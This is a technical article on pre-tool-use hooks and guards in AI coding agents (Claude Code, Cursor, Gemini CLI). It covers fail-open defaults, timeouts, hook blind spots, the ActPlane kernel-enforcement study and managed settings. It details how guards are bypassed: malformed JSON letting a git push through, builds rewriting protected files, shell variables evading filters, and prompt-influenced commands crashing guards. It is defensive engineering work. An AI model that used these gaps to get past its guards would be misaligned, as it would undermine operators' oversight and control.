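Nothing in this exchange shows that a person chose SQLite. A script could pick the first option every time, and the model would continue as though the user had decided. Anthropic is stricter with MCP tools whose server marks them as requiring user interaction. A hook can't skip the prompt for those, with or without `updatedInput`, because Claude Code can't confirm that the hook collected an answer. Claude Code can't confirm this for `AskUserQuestion` either, but it accepts the hook's answer anyway. That is reasonable when the user installed the hook for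 this purpose, but it also lets anyone who controls the hook answer as the user.

Since November 9, 2026, `PostToolUse` hooks in cloud sessions of Anthropic's Cowork agent can no longer replace the user's answer after the question has run, according to Anthropic's changelog. The model receives the original answer.

### Rewrite or deny?

The main objection to rewriting is that the model bases its next decision on a command that never ran. The `npm ci` example has this problem. `npm ci` stops with an error if the lock file doesn't match `package.json`, the file that lists the project's dependencies.

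Suppose the model adds a dependency to `package.json` and then requests `npm install`, which would download the package and update the lock file. The hook changes the command to `npm ci`, which fails because the lock file is out of date. Running `npm install` would fix this, but if the model tries it, the hook changes the command again and the same error results. A hook that replaces the text anywhere in a command would also turn `npm install lodash`, a request to add one package, into `npm ci lodash`, which doesn't add it.

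A denial can include a reason that the model can act on, such as "Use npm ci. If you changed package.json, ask the user to update the lock file." The model already has the context to choose between the two cases, while the hook script would have to determine which one applies.

Each denial requires another round trip to the model, and the model may then try something else the team didn't want, such as `yarn install`, which uses a different package manager. Denying each call would waste time and money if a hook makes a change hundreds of times a day and the output means the same to the model either way, as with RTK's shorter directory listings.

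In Claude Code, denying a call is also more dependable than rewriting it when a rule protects something. A denial from one hook applies regardless of what the other hooks return, but one hook's rewrite can override another's. A team that needs `--ignore-scripts` on every installation can have its hook deny any installation that lacks the flag and name the flag in the reason.

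## What happens when a hook crashes, times out or prints invalid output

A hook can block a tool call only if it finishes and returns output the harness can read. If the script's path is mistyped, the script crashes or hangs, or its JSON is malformed, the harness has to handle the call without the hook's verdict. The hook "fails open" if the harness then lets the call proceed, and "fails closed" if the harness blocks it.

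Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI generally fail open. The table gives the defaults for pre-tool-use hooks, as the vendors documented them between August and November 2026.

| Failure | Claude Code | Cursor | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing script | Continues, with an error notice | Continues | Continues, with a warning |
| Crash | Continues, with an error notice | Continues | Continues, with a warning |
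| Timeout | Continues | Continues | Not documented |
| Invalid JSON | Continues, with an error notice | Continues | Continues, and the user sees the output as a message |
| Unreachable HTTP endpoint | Continues | No HTTP hooks | No HTTP hooks |
| Setting that blocks the call instead | `onFailure: "block"` | `failClosed: true` | None documented |

In Claude Code, "continues" means the call goes on to the normal permission check, so deny rules and prompts still apply. If a hook that checks `git push` crashes in `bypassPermissions` mode and no permission rule matches, the push runs.

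The row for missing scripts has an exception for hooks run with Python, because the exit code depends on which program fails to find the script. A shell returns 127 and Node.js returns 1, which both count as ordinary failures. Python returns 2 when it can't open a script file, and 2 is the code for blocking. A hook that runs `python3 guard.py` with a wrong path will therefore block every matching call in all three products. On `Stop` and a few other events, Claude Code ignores exit code 2 if the error message reports a missing file, but it doesn't do this on `PreToolUse`.

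### A missing script in Claude Code

Since version 2.1.295, a command or HTTP hook in Claude Code can have an `onFailure` field. Anthropic's example runs a Node.js script before every `Bash` command. Under the matcher `Bash`, the hook itself has these fields:

```json
{
  "type": "command",
  "onFailure": "block",
  "command": "node",
  "args": ["${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/check-command.js"]
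}
```

To test the setting, the user leaves `check-command.js` out of the project and asks the agent to run `ls`, which lists the files in a directory. Node.js can't find the script and exits with an error. Claude Code blocks `ls` and reports this, slightly shortened:

```text
PreToolUse:Bash hook error: [node .../check-command.js]:
failed; blocking because onFailure is "block"
Error: Cannot find module '.../check-command.js'
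```

Without the `onFailure` line, the same missing script produces a `hook error` notice in the transcript, and `ls` still runs. Anthropic advises watching for that notice the first time a policy hook should run, but in an unattended job there may be nobody to see it.

With `"block"` set, each of these counts as a failure:

- The hook can't start.
- The script exits with a code other than 0 or 2.
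- The hook reaches its timeout.
- The output is JSON that Claude Code can't parse or whose fields don't fit the expected format.
- An HTTP hook can't connect, receives a status outside the 200s, or gets a response body that is neither empty nor a JSON object.

The exit code now counts even if the script has printed a valid approval, so a script that prints `allow` and then crashes during a later check no longer approves the call. But under `"block"`, a script that exits with 1 on purpose to show a warning also blocks the call. It should exit with 0 and put the warning in `systemMessage` instead.

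`onFailure` isn't available for MCP tool hooks and has no effect on hooks that run in the background. If a security scanner runs as an MCP server and its check must fail closed, the team can call the scanner from a command hook instead.

Anthropic doesn't document how versions before 2.1.295 handle the field, so if developers run different versions, it makes sense to repeat the missing-script test on the oldest one.

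### A command that broke its own guard

Cursor's equivalent is `failClosed`, which is `false` by default:

```json
{
  "version": 1,
  "hooks": {
    "preToolUse": [
      {
        "command": "python3 .cursor/hooks/guard.py",
        "matcher": "Shell",
        "timeout": 10,
        "failClosed": true
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Cursor lists crashes, timeouts and invalid JSON as the failures that then block the action, and recommends the setting for security-critical hooks on `beforeMCPExecution`.

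A bug report on Cursor's forum, *beforeShellExecution hook*, shows how the default can defeat a guard. The user, who had version 2.5.17, wrote a shell script to block `git push`. The script recognised a push correctly and built its denial by pasting the command into a JSON template:

```text
"agent_message": "Blocked command: $command"
```

This worked for a plain `git push`. Then the agent tried to run a commit with a multi-line message, followed by `&& git push`. The quotation marks and line breaks in the command made the JSON invalid. Cursor couldn't parse the denial, so it let the command run, and the push went through with no sign that a hook had tried to block it.

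The command under review caused the failure, and the model writes that command. A model that has never seen the script can trigger the bug by accident with an ordinary commit message, and an attacker who can influence the model through text it reads could trigger it deliberately. Crashes and timeouts can also depend on the command. For example, some search patterns take an extremely long time on certain inputs, so a long enough command might keep a guard running until it times out.

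Someone replying for Cursor in the thread agreed that failing open is "the wrong default" for security hooks and passed the report on. The September documentation still has that default, so users have to set `failClosed` themselves. The script still needs fixing too, because under `failClosed` a malformed denial blocks the command but loses its explanation. The workaround in the bug report is to build the output with `jq`, a command-line JSON processor that escapes special characters.

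The same script would also fail open in the other two products, after adjusting the field names.

### Making a Gemini CLI hook fail closed

Gemini CLI has no documented equivalent of `onFailure` or `failClosed`. Google lists five configuration fields for a hook: `type`, `command`, `name`, `timeout` and `description`. The script itself has to turn its failures into exit code 2, which Google describes as suitable for "security stops or script failures".

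In Python, a guard can catch its own errors:

```python
try:
    call = json.load(sys.stdin)
    forbidden = is_forbidden(call["tool_input"]["command"])
except Exception as error:
    print(f"The guard failed: {error}", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

If the input isn't valid JSON, a field is missing or `is_forbidden` crashes, the script blocks the call. This also works in Claude Code and Cursor, including versions without a failure setting. But the script can't block the call if it never starts, for example because Python isn't installed or the file contains a syntax error.

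Since the `command` field holds a shell command, the shell can cover most of those cases. This entry is for Linux:

```json
{
  "name": "guard",
  "type": "command",
  "command": "timeout 4 $GEMINI_PROJECT_DIR/.gemini/hooks/guard.py || { echo 'The guard failed' >&2; exit 2; }",
  "timeout": 5000
}
```

The Linux program `timeout` stops the script after four seconds, one second before Gemini CLI would. If the script is missing, crashes or takes too long, the part after `||` runs and returns exit code 2. The script should return its ordinary denials as JSON with exit code 0, so that only real failures produce the message "The guard failed".

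If a hook prints invalid JSON and exits with code 0, the tool call still goes through. Google suggests checking the JSON with `jq` before printing it, but this sample script, too, exits with 1 when the check fails, and a hook must exit with 2 to block the call.

### Timeouts and their units

A hook that hangs does more visible harm than one that crashes, because the agent waits for it. The three products have different timeouts and don't all specify them in the same unit.

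| | Unit of `timeout` | Default | Effect of `timeout: 30` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Seconds | 600 for command, HTTP and MCP tool hooks | 30 seconds |
| Cursor | Seconds | A "platform default", with no published number | 30 seconds |
| Gemini CLI | Milliseconds | 60,000 | 0.03 seconds |

Claude Code reads a hook's timeout in seconds, but Gemini CLI reads it in milliseconds, so a hook copied over with `timeout: 30` has only 0.03 seconds to run. Python or Node.js may need that long to start, so Gemini CLI may stop the script before it has read its input. Google doesn't document whether the tool call then goes ahead. If Gemini CLI treats a timeout like other hook failures, it allows the call, and the hook has no effect even though its settings look right. Users can test their installed version with a hook that sleeps for two seconds and then exits with code 2, with its timeout set to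 1,000. If a harmless command still runs, Gemini CLI allows calls when a hook times out.

A timeout copied from Gemini CLI to Claude Code becomes 1,000 times longer. A value of 5000 means five seconds in Gemini CLI, but it lets a script in Claude Code hang for 83 minutes.

Even Claude Code's default timeout of ten minutes is long for a hook that checks commands before they run. Suppose the hook checks each command with a company server, and the server stops responding without closing the connection. The agent waits ten minutes, then Claude Code cancels the hook, discards anything it has printed, and sends the command to the permission check without the hook having checked it. The agent then waits another ten minutes on the next command. Setting `onFailure: "block"` would stop the commands from running but would not shorten the wait.

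Google recommends timeouts of 1 to 5 seconds for fast checks, 10 to 30 seconds for network requests and 30 to 60 seconds for heavy computation. These values are reasonable for the other products too, after converting the unit. Giving the network request inside the script a shorter limit than the hook also helps. With a request limit of 5 seconds and a hook timeout of 15, the script still has time to exit with code 2 and report that the policy server didn't respond.

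### Failures that look like success

`onFailure` and `failClosed` only help if the harness can tell that something went wrong. Anthropic's own example script against `rm -rf` begins by extracting the command with `jq`:

```bash
COMMAND=$(jq -r '.tool_input.command')
```

If `jq` isn't installed, this line fails, but the shell script continues with an empty `COMMAND`. The search for `rm -rf` then finds nothing, and the script exits with 0. Claude Code receives a normal success without a decision, so `onFailure: "block"` doesn't apply. Anthropic tells readers to install `jq` first, but a colleague who gets the script from a shared repository may not have it.

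Without `jq`, the forum user's Cursor script has a worse failure than the other script, because it prints an explicit `"permission": "allow"` whenever its search finds nothing. Adding `|| exit 2` after the line that extracts the command fixes the problem in both scripts.

Stray text can have the same effect. It can make Claude Code read a JSON denial as plain text, which Anthropic doesn't count as a failure of a command hook, so the denial is lost even with `onFailure: "block"`. The exact form of the stray text matters:

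| Standard output before exit code 0 | How Claude Code reads it | Result with `onFailure: "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| A line of text, then the denial | Plain text | The call continues |
| The denial, then a line of text | Plain text | The call continues |
| A one-line JSON log entry, then the denial on one line | Invalid JSON | Claude Code blocks the call |
| A denial with an unescaped quotation mark | Invalid JSON | Claude Code blocks the call |

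Gemini CLI has no documented setting for blocking a call when a hook prints stray text. In both products, a hook avoids the problem if it denies calls by exiting with code 2.

A denial from a background process also gets lost, because it arrives after Claude Code has stopped reading. The script should finish its check first and start only the less important work in the background:

```bash
hooks="$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR/.claude/hooks"
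"$hooks/check.sh" || exit $?
"$hooks/upload.sh" >/dev/null 2>&1 &
```

The `&` at the end starts the upload in the background, and `>/dev/null 2>&1` discards its output. Without that redirection, Claude Code would block the call even if the check had approved it, and the error would include "refusing to honor the suspect capture". This is one of the few places where Claude Code fails closed by default.

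### Windows without Git Bash

On Windows machines without Git Bash, a hook failure can also block the tool call if a command hook for `PreToolUse` or `PermissionRequest` relies on a shell and has no `onFailure` setting. Claude Code accepts only exit codes 0 and 2 as the hook's decision, so exit code 1 counts as a failure even if the script has printed JSON that allows the call.

Anthropic doesn't give a reason for the exception, but it plausibly exists because commands written for Bash often fail in PowerShell, which Claude Code uses to run the hook's command when Git Bash is missing. If those failures let calls through, a team's shared guards could stop working on every machine without Git Bash.

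If a hook command consists only of a quoted path, such as `"C:\Tools\guard.exe"`, PowerShell prints the path instead of running the program. Claude Code detects this and reports that "PowerShell started no program". Putting `&` before the quoted path and setting `"shell": "powershell"` makes PowerShell run the program.

The exception disappears when someone installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds Git Bash. A guard that used to block on failure will then fail open, even though nobody has edited its configuration. The exception also doesn't cover hooks that start a program directly through `args`, without a shell. Anthropic therefore recommends setting `onFailure: "block"` for any guard that must block when it fails. A PowerShell guard also needs `"shell": "powershell"`, or Claude Code will run it in Git Bash after the installation.

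### Callbacks in the Agent SDK

Developers building applications on Anthropic's Agent SDK can write hooks as callbacks, which are functions inside the application. Unlike a command hook, a `PreToolUse` callback that exceeds its timeout blocks the tool call, according to Anthropic's page on SDK hooks. The default timeout is also 600 seconds. The model receives a message that the hook didn't respond, and the turn continues. Before version 2.1.210, Claude Code reported the timeout as a rejection by the user, which made unattended sessions stop and wait for input.

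However, a callback that crashes fails open. The application receives a warning, and the call goes on to the permission check. A guard that queries a database therefore blocks a command if the database is slow, but lets it go on to that check if the database refuses the connection and the callback raises an error.

Anthropic's changelog entry for November 3, 2026, lists a new setting that blocks the call in that case too. It is `onFailure: "block"` in TypeScript and `on_failure="block"` in Python, and it requires version 0.3.317 of the TypeScript SDK or 0.2.177 of the Python SDK. If the installed version of Claude Code doesn't support the setting, the query fails at startup, before any prompt reaches the model, instead of running without it.

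The setting can catch out authors of simple guards, because a callback that returns nothing also counts as a failure:

```python
async def guard(input_data, tool_use_id, context):
    if "rm -rf" in input_data["tool_input"]["command"]:
        return denial
    return {}
```

Without the last line, the function returns nothing for a harmless command, and with `on_failure="block"` Claude Code would block that command. `{}` means the hook returns no decision. A guard shouldn't catch its own errors and return `{}`, because that turns a crash into a normal result.

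### Choosing between the two

Many hooks do jobs such as logging commands or formatting code. Failing open is the right default for these, because the agent shouldn't stop working when one of them breaks. The argument for making guard hooks fail closed is that people notice the failure sooner. Someone will complain within minutes if a guard blocks everything, but a guard that lets everything through looks the same as a working one that has had nothing to block, and in an unattended job the error notices may go unread for months.

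Failing closed can disable the agent, though. If a developer adds a hook with the matcher `*` and `onFailure: "block"` but mistypes the path, Claude Code blocks nearly every tool call, including the calls the agent would need to read and correct the settings file, so a person has to fix it by hand. If the hook is in a shared repository and needs Node.js, it stops the agent for every colleague who hasn't installed Node.js. If it is an HTTP hook, one server outage stops every developer's agent.

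Claude Code can't disable a single hook while leaving it in the configuration, so a developer in a hurry might respond to a failing hook by setting `disableAllHooks`. This also turns off the guards that still work.

Other vendors handle these failures differently. In GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, command hooks fail closed on a crash or any non-zero exit code, even if the script has printed an approval. But a timeout always lets the call continue to the normal permission check, even for hooks an administrator has installed as company policy. HTTP hooks also fail open. This limits the disruption from a slow server, but it means that a security check can be skipped when the service behind it is overloaded. Augment Code's agent, Auggie, fails open on both crashes and timeouts, and the company tells developers to make security hooks exit with code 2 when they can't reach a decision. Mistral's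 Vibe has a `strict` setting, off by default, that turns failures into denials.

A narrow filter makes failing closed much less disruptive. In Claude Code, a guard with the condition `Bash(git push *)` and `onFailure: "block"` runs only for pushes and for commands that Claude Code can't fully analyse, such as those containing `$(...)`. If the script breaks, the agent can still read files, edit code and run most tests. The developer finds out that the guard needs repair when a push is blocked.

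## Actions that a hook does not see, or sees only in part

A hook can work correctly and still miss a change, because its input describes only the call the model requested. For a file edit, that is nearly enough, since the arguments contain the path and the new text. For a shell command, the hook receives the command as text, but the programs it starts can read and write files. Those reads and writes aren't tool calls, so no further hook runs for them. This limit applies to Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI.

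### A build that rewrites a protected file

Suppose a team keeps its release number in `src/version.ts` and wants only its release job to change that file. The team adds a Claude Code `PreToolUse` hook with the matcher `Edit|Write` that denies any call with that path. If the model tries to edit the file, Claude Code blocks the edit.

The project also has a build script that writes the current date into `src/version.ts`. Later the model requests `npm run build` only to check that its code compiles. The matcher doesn't select `Bash`, so the hook doesn't run, and the build changes the file.

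Adding `Bash` to the matcher wouldn't solve the problem, because the script would learn only this about the action:

```json
{
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": { "command": "npm run build" }
}
```

The file's name doesn't appear. To predict the change, the script would have to look up the build command in `package.json` and work out what that program, and every program it starts, will do.

Anthropic now describes such hooks more carefully. In July 2026, its guide introduced an example as a way to "prevent Claude from modifying sensitive files". By November, Anthropic described the same example as stopping the `Edit` and `Write` tools, and warned that shell commands can still change the files.

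### Checking the files afterwards

If a hook must cover every file change, Anthropic recommends inspecting the working tree, which is the project's files on disk. A `Stop` hook can do this once per turn, when the model finishes responding. To check after each command, a hook can also match `Bash` and run `git status --porcelain`, which lists files that differ from the last commit and new files that Git doesn't track yet.

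A `PostToolUse` script for the example could look like this:

```python
#!/usr/bin/env python3
import subprocess, sys

status = subprocess.run(
    ["git", "status", "--porcelain"],
    capture_output=True, text=True, check=True,
).stdout

if "src/version.ts" in status:
    print("src/version.ts differs from the last commit", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

On `PostToolUse`, exit code 2 only makes Claude Code show the script's message to the model, which can then restore the file. The message repeats after every later command until someone restores or commits the file. To report each change once, the script would have to save a checksum of the file and compare it on the next run.

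If the build rewrites the file and then stops with an error, Claude Code fires `PostToolUseFailure` instead of `PostToolUse`, so the script needs to be registered for both events. By default, `git status` also leaves out files that Git ignores, which in most projects include `.env`. A checksum works for those files as well.

The `Stop` hook adds less overhead, and exiting with code 2 keeps the agent working, so the model can restore the file before the user takes over. However, the hook doesn't run if the user interrupts the turn or an API error ends it. Changes from that turn then go unreported until a later turn ends normally.

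Anthropic's reference describes two other ways to do this. One is a `FileChanged` hook, which runs when a watched file changes on disk, even if a program outside Claude Code changed it. Its matcher lists names of files in the working directory, and a `SessionStart` hook can add absolute paths for files elsewhere. A `FileChanged` hook can't block the change. If it rewrites the file, it triggers itself again, so it should write only when there is something to correct.

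Claude Code can pass `PostToolUse` hooks a list of the files that a `Bash` command changed, in a field called `bashEditDiff`. This requires version 2.1.269 or later, and the list holds at most 200 files. It can miss a change or include a file that another process changed at the same time, and it doesn't cover background commands. Anthropic recommends it for finding what to review, but not for enforcing a policy.

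### Limiting what a command can write

Anthropic suggests adding an `Edit` deny rule for each protected path, such as `Edit(/.env)`, to prevent changes. The rule blocks edits by the file tools and some of the shell commands that would change the file. For the remaining commands, Anthropic suggests the sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict what a command can do.

The University of Vermont makes the same distinction in its guidance on Claude Code. It treats the built-in file tools as one path to a file and `Bash`, with the processes it starts, as another, and warns that a control on one path "does not automatically cover the other".

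Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the sandbox uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. The sandbox's restrictions also apply to the scripts and programs that a command starts. If the sandbox forbids writing to `src/version.ts`, the write fails no matter which program attempts it.

That is the right result for `.env` but awkward for the version file, because the build may stop when it can't write the date. The team would do better to let the build run and restore the file afterwards, or to have the build script write the date elsewhere.

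### Gaps that the vendors document

Other gaps don't involve shell commands. They occur when the harness acts without a tool call or hasn't loaded the hook. The table lists the gaps as Anthropic documented them in November 2026 and as Cursor documented them in September.

| Product | What the hook misses | Documented complement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A file the user mentions with `@` | A `Read` deny rule, or a setting that turns the insertion off |
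| Claude Code | A skill the user types, such as `/deploy` | A `UserPromptExpansion` hook |
| Claude Code | The loading of a CLAUDE.md file | An `InstructionsLoaded` hook, which can log but not block |
| Cursor | Early read-only turns of a cloud agent | None |
| Cursor | Any cloud agent action, if the hook is at user level | A project hook, or a team or enterprise hook on Enterprise plans |
| Cursor | Files read for inline completions (Tab) | A `beforeTabFileRead` hook |

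When a Claude Code user writes `@config/keys.json` in a message, Claude Code inserts the file's contents while it builds the prompt. No `PreToolUse` hook runs, not even one that matches `Read`. A hook meant to keep a file from the model therefore blocks only the model's own requests to read it. A `Read` deny rule can also block these insertions for specific paths.

Since version 2.1.299, users can also set `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FILE_MENTIONS=1`. The model then receives only the path and a note to read the file with its tools, and the `Read` hook runs if it does. Anthropic says Claude Code ignores this variable in project and local settings, so a team can't turn off the insertion for everyone by committing the setting to the repository.

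When the model starts a skill, it calls the `Skill` tool, which fires `PreToolUse`. When the user types a command such as `/deploy staging`, Claude Code expands the skill directly and fires `UserPromptExpansion` instead. A hook on that event receives the skill's name and arguments and can block the expansion, for example if an approval file is missing. A team that wants to restrict a skill however it starts needs hooks on both events.

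Claude Code also rejects some calls before any hook runs, such as calls to a tool that doesn't exist. A rejected call has no effect on the machine, but an audit log written by a `PreToolUse` hook won't include it.

According to Cursor, its cloud agents sometimes begin in a read-only environment, and hooks don't run until the agent has a writable one. Until then, the agent can still read files, so a `beforeReadFile` hook that blocks reads of files containing private keys gives no protection. Keeping the keys out of the repository is safer.

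User-level hooks don't run in Cursor's cloud agents because the cloud machine has no access to the user's home directory. Moving the hook to `.cursor/hooks.json` in the repository solves this. Claude Code's cloud sessions similarly don't read the user's local settings file.

A rule about one MCP server is harder to move to Cursor's cloud, because `beforeMCPExecution` doesn't run there and `preToolUse` doesn't identify the server.

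### Why the `if` filter is only best-effort

Claude Code's `if` filter also checks only the text of a command. In `git $ACTION`, the shell fills in the variable after the filter has run, so the filter can't determine whether the command is a push. For this reason, Anthropic recommends permission rules for hard limits.

Even a hard deny rule can miss some actions. Suppose a project's `npm run release` command ends by pushing to the Git server. A deny rule for `Bash(git push *)` would miss that push, as the filter does, because the text of the command doesn't contain `git push`. A team that must control every push can protect the branch on the server, which receives pushes from all programs.

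### What projects ask of their agents

How much this limit matters depends on the rules that teams want to enforce. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md instruction files of 64 popular projects, collected on May 23, 2026. Language models split the files into 2,116 statements and labelled them, and people checked a sample of 100. The study classed 1,361 statements (64%) as policies that require, forbid or restrict an action, and the rest as descriptions of the project.

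The policies differ in what a program would need in order to check them:

| Needed for the check | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of a file | 38% | Use `const` instead of `let` |
| One command, file access or network connection | 29% | Never push to the main branch |
| A record of earlier events | 16% | Run the tests before committing |
| Judgement about reasoning or style | 17% | Explain a change before making it |

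A hook suits the first group because it can search the new text before the file tool writes it. It can also enforce many rules in the second group, as long as the forbidden action appears in the request. The third group is harder. A script can record that the tests passed, but the record is out of date as soon as a file changes, and the script may never detect a change made by a build. Of the 64 projects, 81% had at least one policy of this kind.

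Many policies also leave out details that a script needs. For example, "Run the tests" doesn't name the test command. About 74% of the policies that a program could check depended on details like this from the project or the current task.

### How ActPlane follows a command's effects

ActPlane, a research system by Zheng and colleagues, enforces policies inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program needs the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. ActPlane attaches its checks at these points using eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel.

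Two rules in ActPlane's language, adapted to the example project, might look like this:

```text
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule protect-version:
  block write "**/src/version.ts" if AGENT
  because "Only the release job changes this file"

rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
  unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0 since write "**/*.ts"
  because "Run npm test, then commit"
```

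`block` refuses an operation before it happens, `kill` ends the process that performed it, and `notify` only sends advice. The second rule allows a commit only if the tests have passed since the last change to a TypeScript file.

With the first rule loaded, the build goes differently:

1. ActPlane labels the agent's process `AGENT` when it starts.
2. The agent runs `npm run build`. The new process inherits the label, and so does every program that the build starts.
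3. One of these programs tries to write to `src/version.ts`.
4. The kernel finds the label and the matching rule, and refuses the write.
5. ActPlane records the reason in a feedback file, and one of the agent's own hooks passes it to the model.

Labels can also follow data. A process that reads `.env` can pick up a label from it, and a rule can then stop that process from connecting to an outside server.

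ActPlane leaves much of the rule-writing to agents, because an agent working on the project can find out which command runs the tests. An agent can add rules for itself and its subagents, but it can't weaken rules that someone loaded before it started. Only those earlier rules count as a security guarantee. The rules an agent writes while working help it comply, but a compromised agent could write none.

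### What the tests found

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 38 of the policies from their study. For each policy, a model produced two action sequences that complied with it and three that broke it. One of the three broke it directly through a tool call, and the other two broke it through a script or another file with a harmless-looking entry point. The agent then continued for up to five steps, and a language model judged whether it had complied in the end.

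| System | Correct outcomes | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant sequences wrongly stopped (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns on tool calls, as in hooks | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| A model judging each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

The systems did about equally well on direct violations. ActPlane's lead came mainly from indirect violations, and the three tool-level systems caught almost none of those that had a harmless-looking entry point. Two thirds of the violations were indirect by design, so the totals don't show how often an agent breaks a rule this way in ordinary work. The hook-like system only matched text against patterns. A hook that checked the working tree after each command, as Anthropic suggests, might have done better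 on rules about files.

ActPlane caught about as many violations without explanations as with them, but in most cases without them the agent received only a generic refusal and didn't go on to comply. When the agent was given a reason, it complied after 97.7% of detections. This supports the earlier advice to put an alternative in a hook's denial message.

Most of ActPlane's errors came from how a model had translated the policies into rules. Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 wrongful stops. ActPlane had also failed to correct 28 violations. After the model revised its rules once using evidence from those violations, ActPlane corrected 26 of them in a rerun. The model had already seen these cases, so the result doesn't show how well the revised rules would work on new ones.

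The checks add little time. With 32 rules loaded, replaying a set of agent actions took 1.9% longer, and compiling the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%. These measurements cover only runs in which no rule fired. An agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, so users would hardly notice the delay.

A second test used 361 workplace tasks designed to lead an agent into unsafe actions. Without ActPlane, the agent acted unsafely in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

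In some of the 28 remaining cases, the harm was in the text of a chat message or file, which ActPlane doesn't check. In others, the agent changed data inside a separate service, such as a database, through a path that ActPlane's kernel checks didn't cover. A pre-tool-use hook has an advantage over ActPlane when the agent makes such a change through an MCP server, because the hook receives the tool's name and arguments before the request leaves the machine.

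## Managed settings and trust in project hooks

A hook stops working once someone deletes it from the configuration, so a company that relies on hooks has to install them where developers can't remove them. Hooks also pose a risk to developers, because a repository they download can contain hooks that strangers wrote and that run on their machines.

### Configuration levels

Each product reads hooks from several places. This table lists them as of late 2026, with system paths for Linux:

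| Level | Claude Code | Cursor | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Managed settings, such as `/etc/claude-code/managed-settings.json` | `/etc/cursor/hooks.json` or the web dashboard | `/etc/gemini-cli/settings.json` |
| Project | `.claude/settings.json` | `.cursor/hooks.json` | `.gemini/settings.json` |
| One user in one project | `.claude/settings.local.json` | — | — |
| User | `~/.claude/settings.json` | `~/.cursor/hooks.json` | `~/.gemini/settings.json` |
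| Add-ons | Plugins, skills and subagents | Plugins | Extensions |

Claude Code combines the hooks from all levels, so a project's hooks run alongside the user's own. If two settings files define the same handler, it runs once.

Claude Code takes `disableAllHooks`, like most settings, from the highest-ranking file that sets it, and a project's file outranks the user's. According to Anthropic, `"disableAllHooks": false` in a project overrides `true` in the user's settings, so hooks that a developer has turned off may run again in that repository. Likewise, a project that sets `true` turns off the developer's personal guard hooks. Starting Claude Code with `--settings '{"disableAllHooks": true}'` overrides the project's value for that run.

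Cursor also runs the matching hooks from every level, but it starts user-level hooks in `~/.cursor/` and project hooks in the project's root. If someone moves a hook with the command `./hooks/guard.sh` from the user file to the project file, Cursor looks for the script in the wrong place. The hook then fails, and by default it lets every call through.

For Gemini CLI, Google ranks project settings highest, followed by user settings, system settings and extensions. This order is odd for company policy because it puts the organisation's file below the repository's. Google says that Gemini CLI merges the levels, but doesn't say whether a project's `BeforeTool` hooks are added to the organisation's or replace them. An administrator can check by testing a project that has its own `BeforeTool` hook.

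### Administrator controls in Claude Code

In Claude Code, only managed settings can remove or disable managed hooks. Setting `disableAllHooks` in a user's or project's settings file doesn't affect them.

An administrator can also restrict everyone else's hooks with two settings described in Anthropic's *Settings reference*, `allowManagedHooksOnly` and `strictPluginOnlyCustomization`. The table compares them with `disableAllHooks`. A "force-enabled" plugin is one that managed settings turn on for all users.

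| Setting | User, project and local hooks | Hooks from other plugins | Hooks from force-enabled plugins | Managed hooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `disableAllHooks` in a user or project file | Off | Off | On | On |
| `disableAllHooks` in managed settings | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| `allowManagedHooksOnly` | Off | Off | On | On |
| `strictPluginOnlyCustomization` for hooks | Off | On | On | On |

`allowManagedHooksOnly` is the stricter way to block unapproved hooks while keeping company hooks running. It checks a plugin's full name, including its marketplace, so a plugin with the same name from another marketplace stays blocked. Hooks that an application registers through the Agent SDK still run.

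The setting can surprise developers because it stops their formatting and logging hooks along with any dangerous ones. Claude Code ignores their custom status lines and file-suggestion commands, which also run programs, and the `/goal` command stops working because it depends on hooks. The setting also disables plugins that install themselves by running a command, even force-enabled ones, unless the administrator explicitly permits them.

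Setting `strictPluginOnlyCustomization` to `["hooks"]` blocks hooks from settings files but still lets plugins supply them. By itself this restricts little, because a developer could package any hook as a plugin. Anthropic recommends combining it with `strictKnownMarketplaces`, which limits where plugins can come from, and `disableSideloadFlags`, which stops developers from loading a plugin for a single run with a command-line option.

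Under this setting, a personal or project skill that defines hooks still loads, but its hooks don't run. It also normally loses its pre-approval for the tools it lists, so the user gets permission prompts for them. This is a sensible precaution, since the missing hook may have been the check that made the pre-approval safe.

Two more settings cover HTTP hooks. `allowedHttpHookUrls` limits the addresses they can contact, and `httpHookAllowedEnvVars` limits the environment variables, such as access tokens, that they can put in request headers. Claude Code merges each list across settings files, so a developer or a project can add an address to the company's list. The lists are therefore better for catching mistakes than for stopping a hostile project, whereas `allowManagedHooksOnly` prevents the project's hooks from running.

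Anthropic's descriptions of these lists differ. The hooks reference from November says that a list at any level also applies to managed hooks, so a developer who allowed only `http://localhost` addresses could block the company's own HTTP hook. According to the newer settings reference, only a list in managed settings applies to managed hooks. Adding the company's address to the managed list avoids the problem under either rule.

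### Delivering managed settings

An administrator can deliver managed settings from a server, through device management or as a file. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* gives these schedules:

| Delivery | How the administrator sets it | When Claude Code reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Server | In the claude.ai admin console or on a self-hosted gateway | At startup, then every hour |
| Device management | As a macOS profile or in the machine-wide Windows registry | At startup, then every 30 minutes |
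| File | As `managed-settings.json` in a system directory | At startup, then whenever the file changes |

Windows also has a registry location for policy, but it is a poor place for a guard because ordinary users can edit it and Claude Code uses it only if no higher-priority source supplies a policy.

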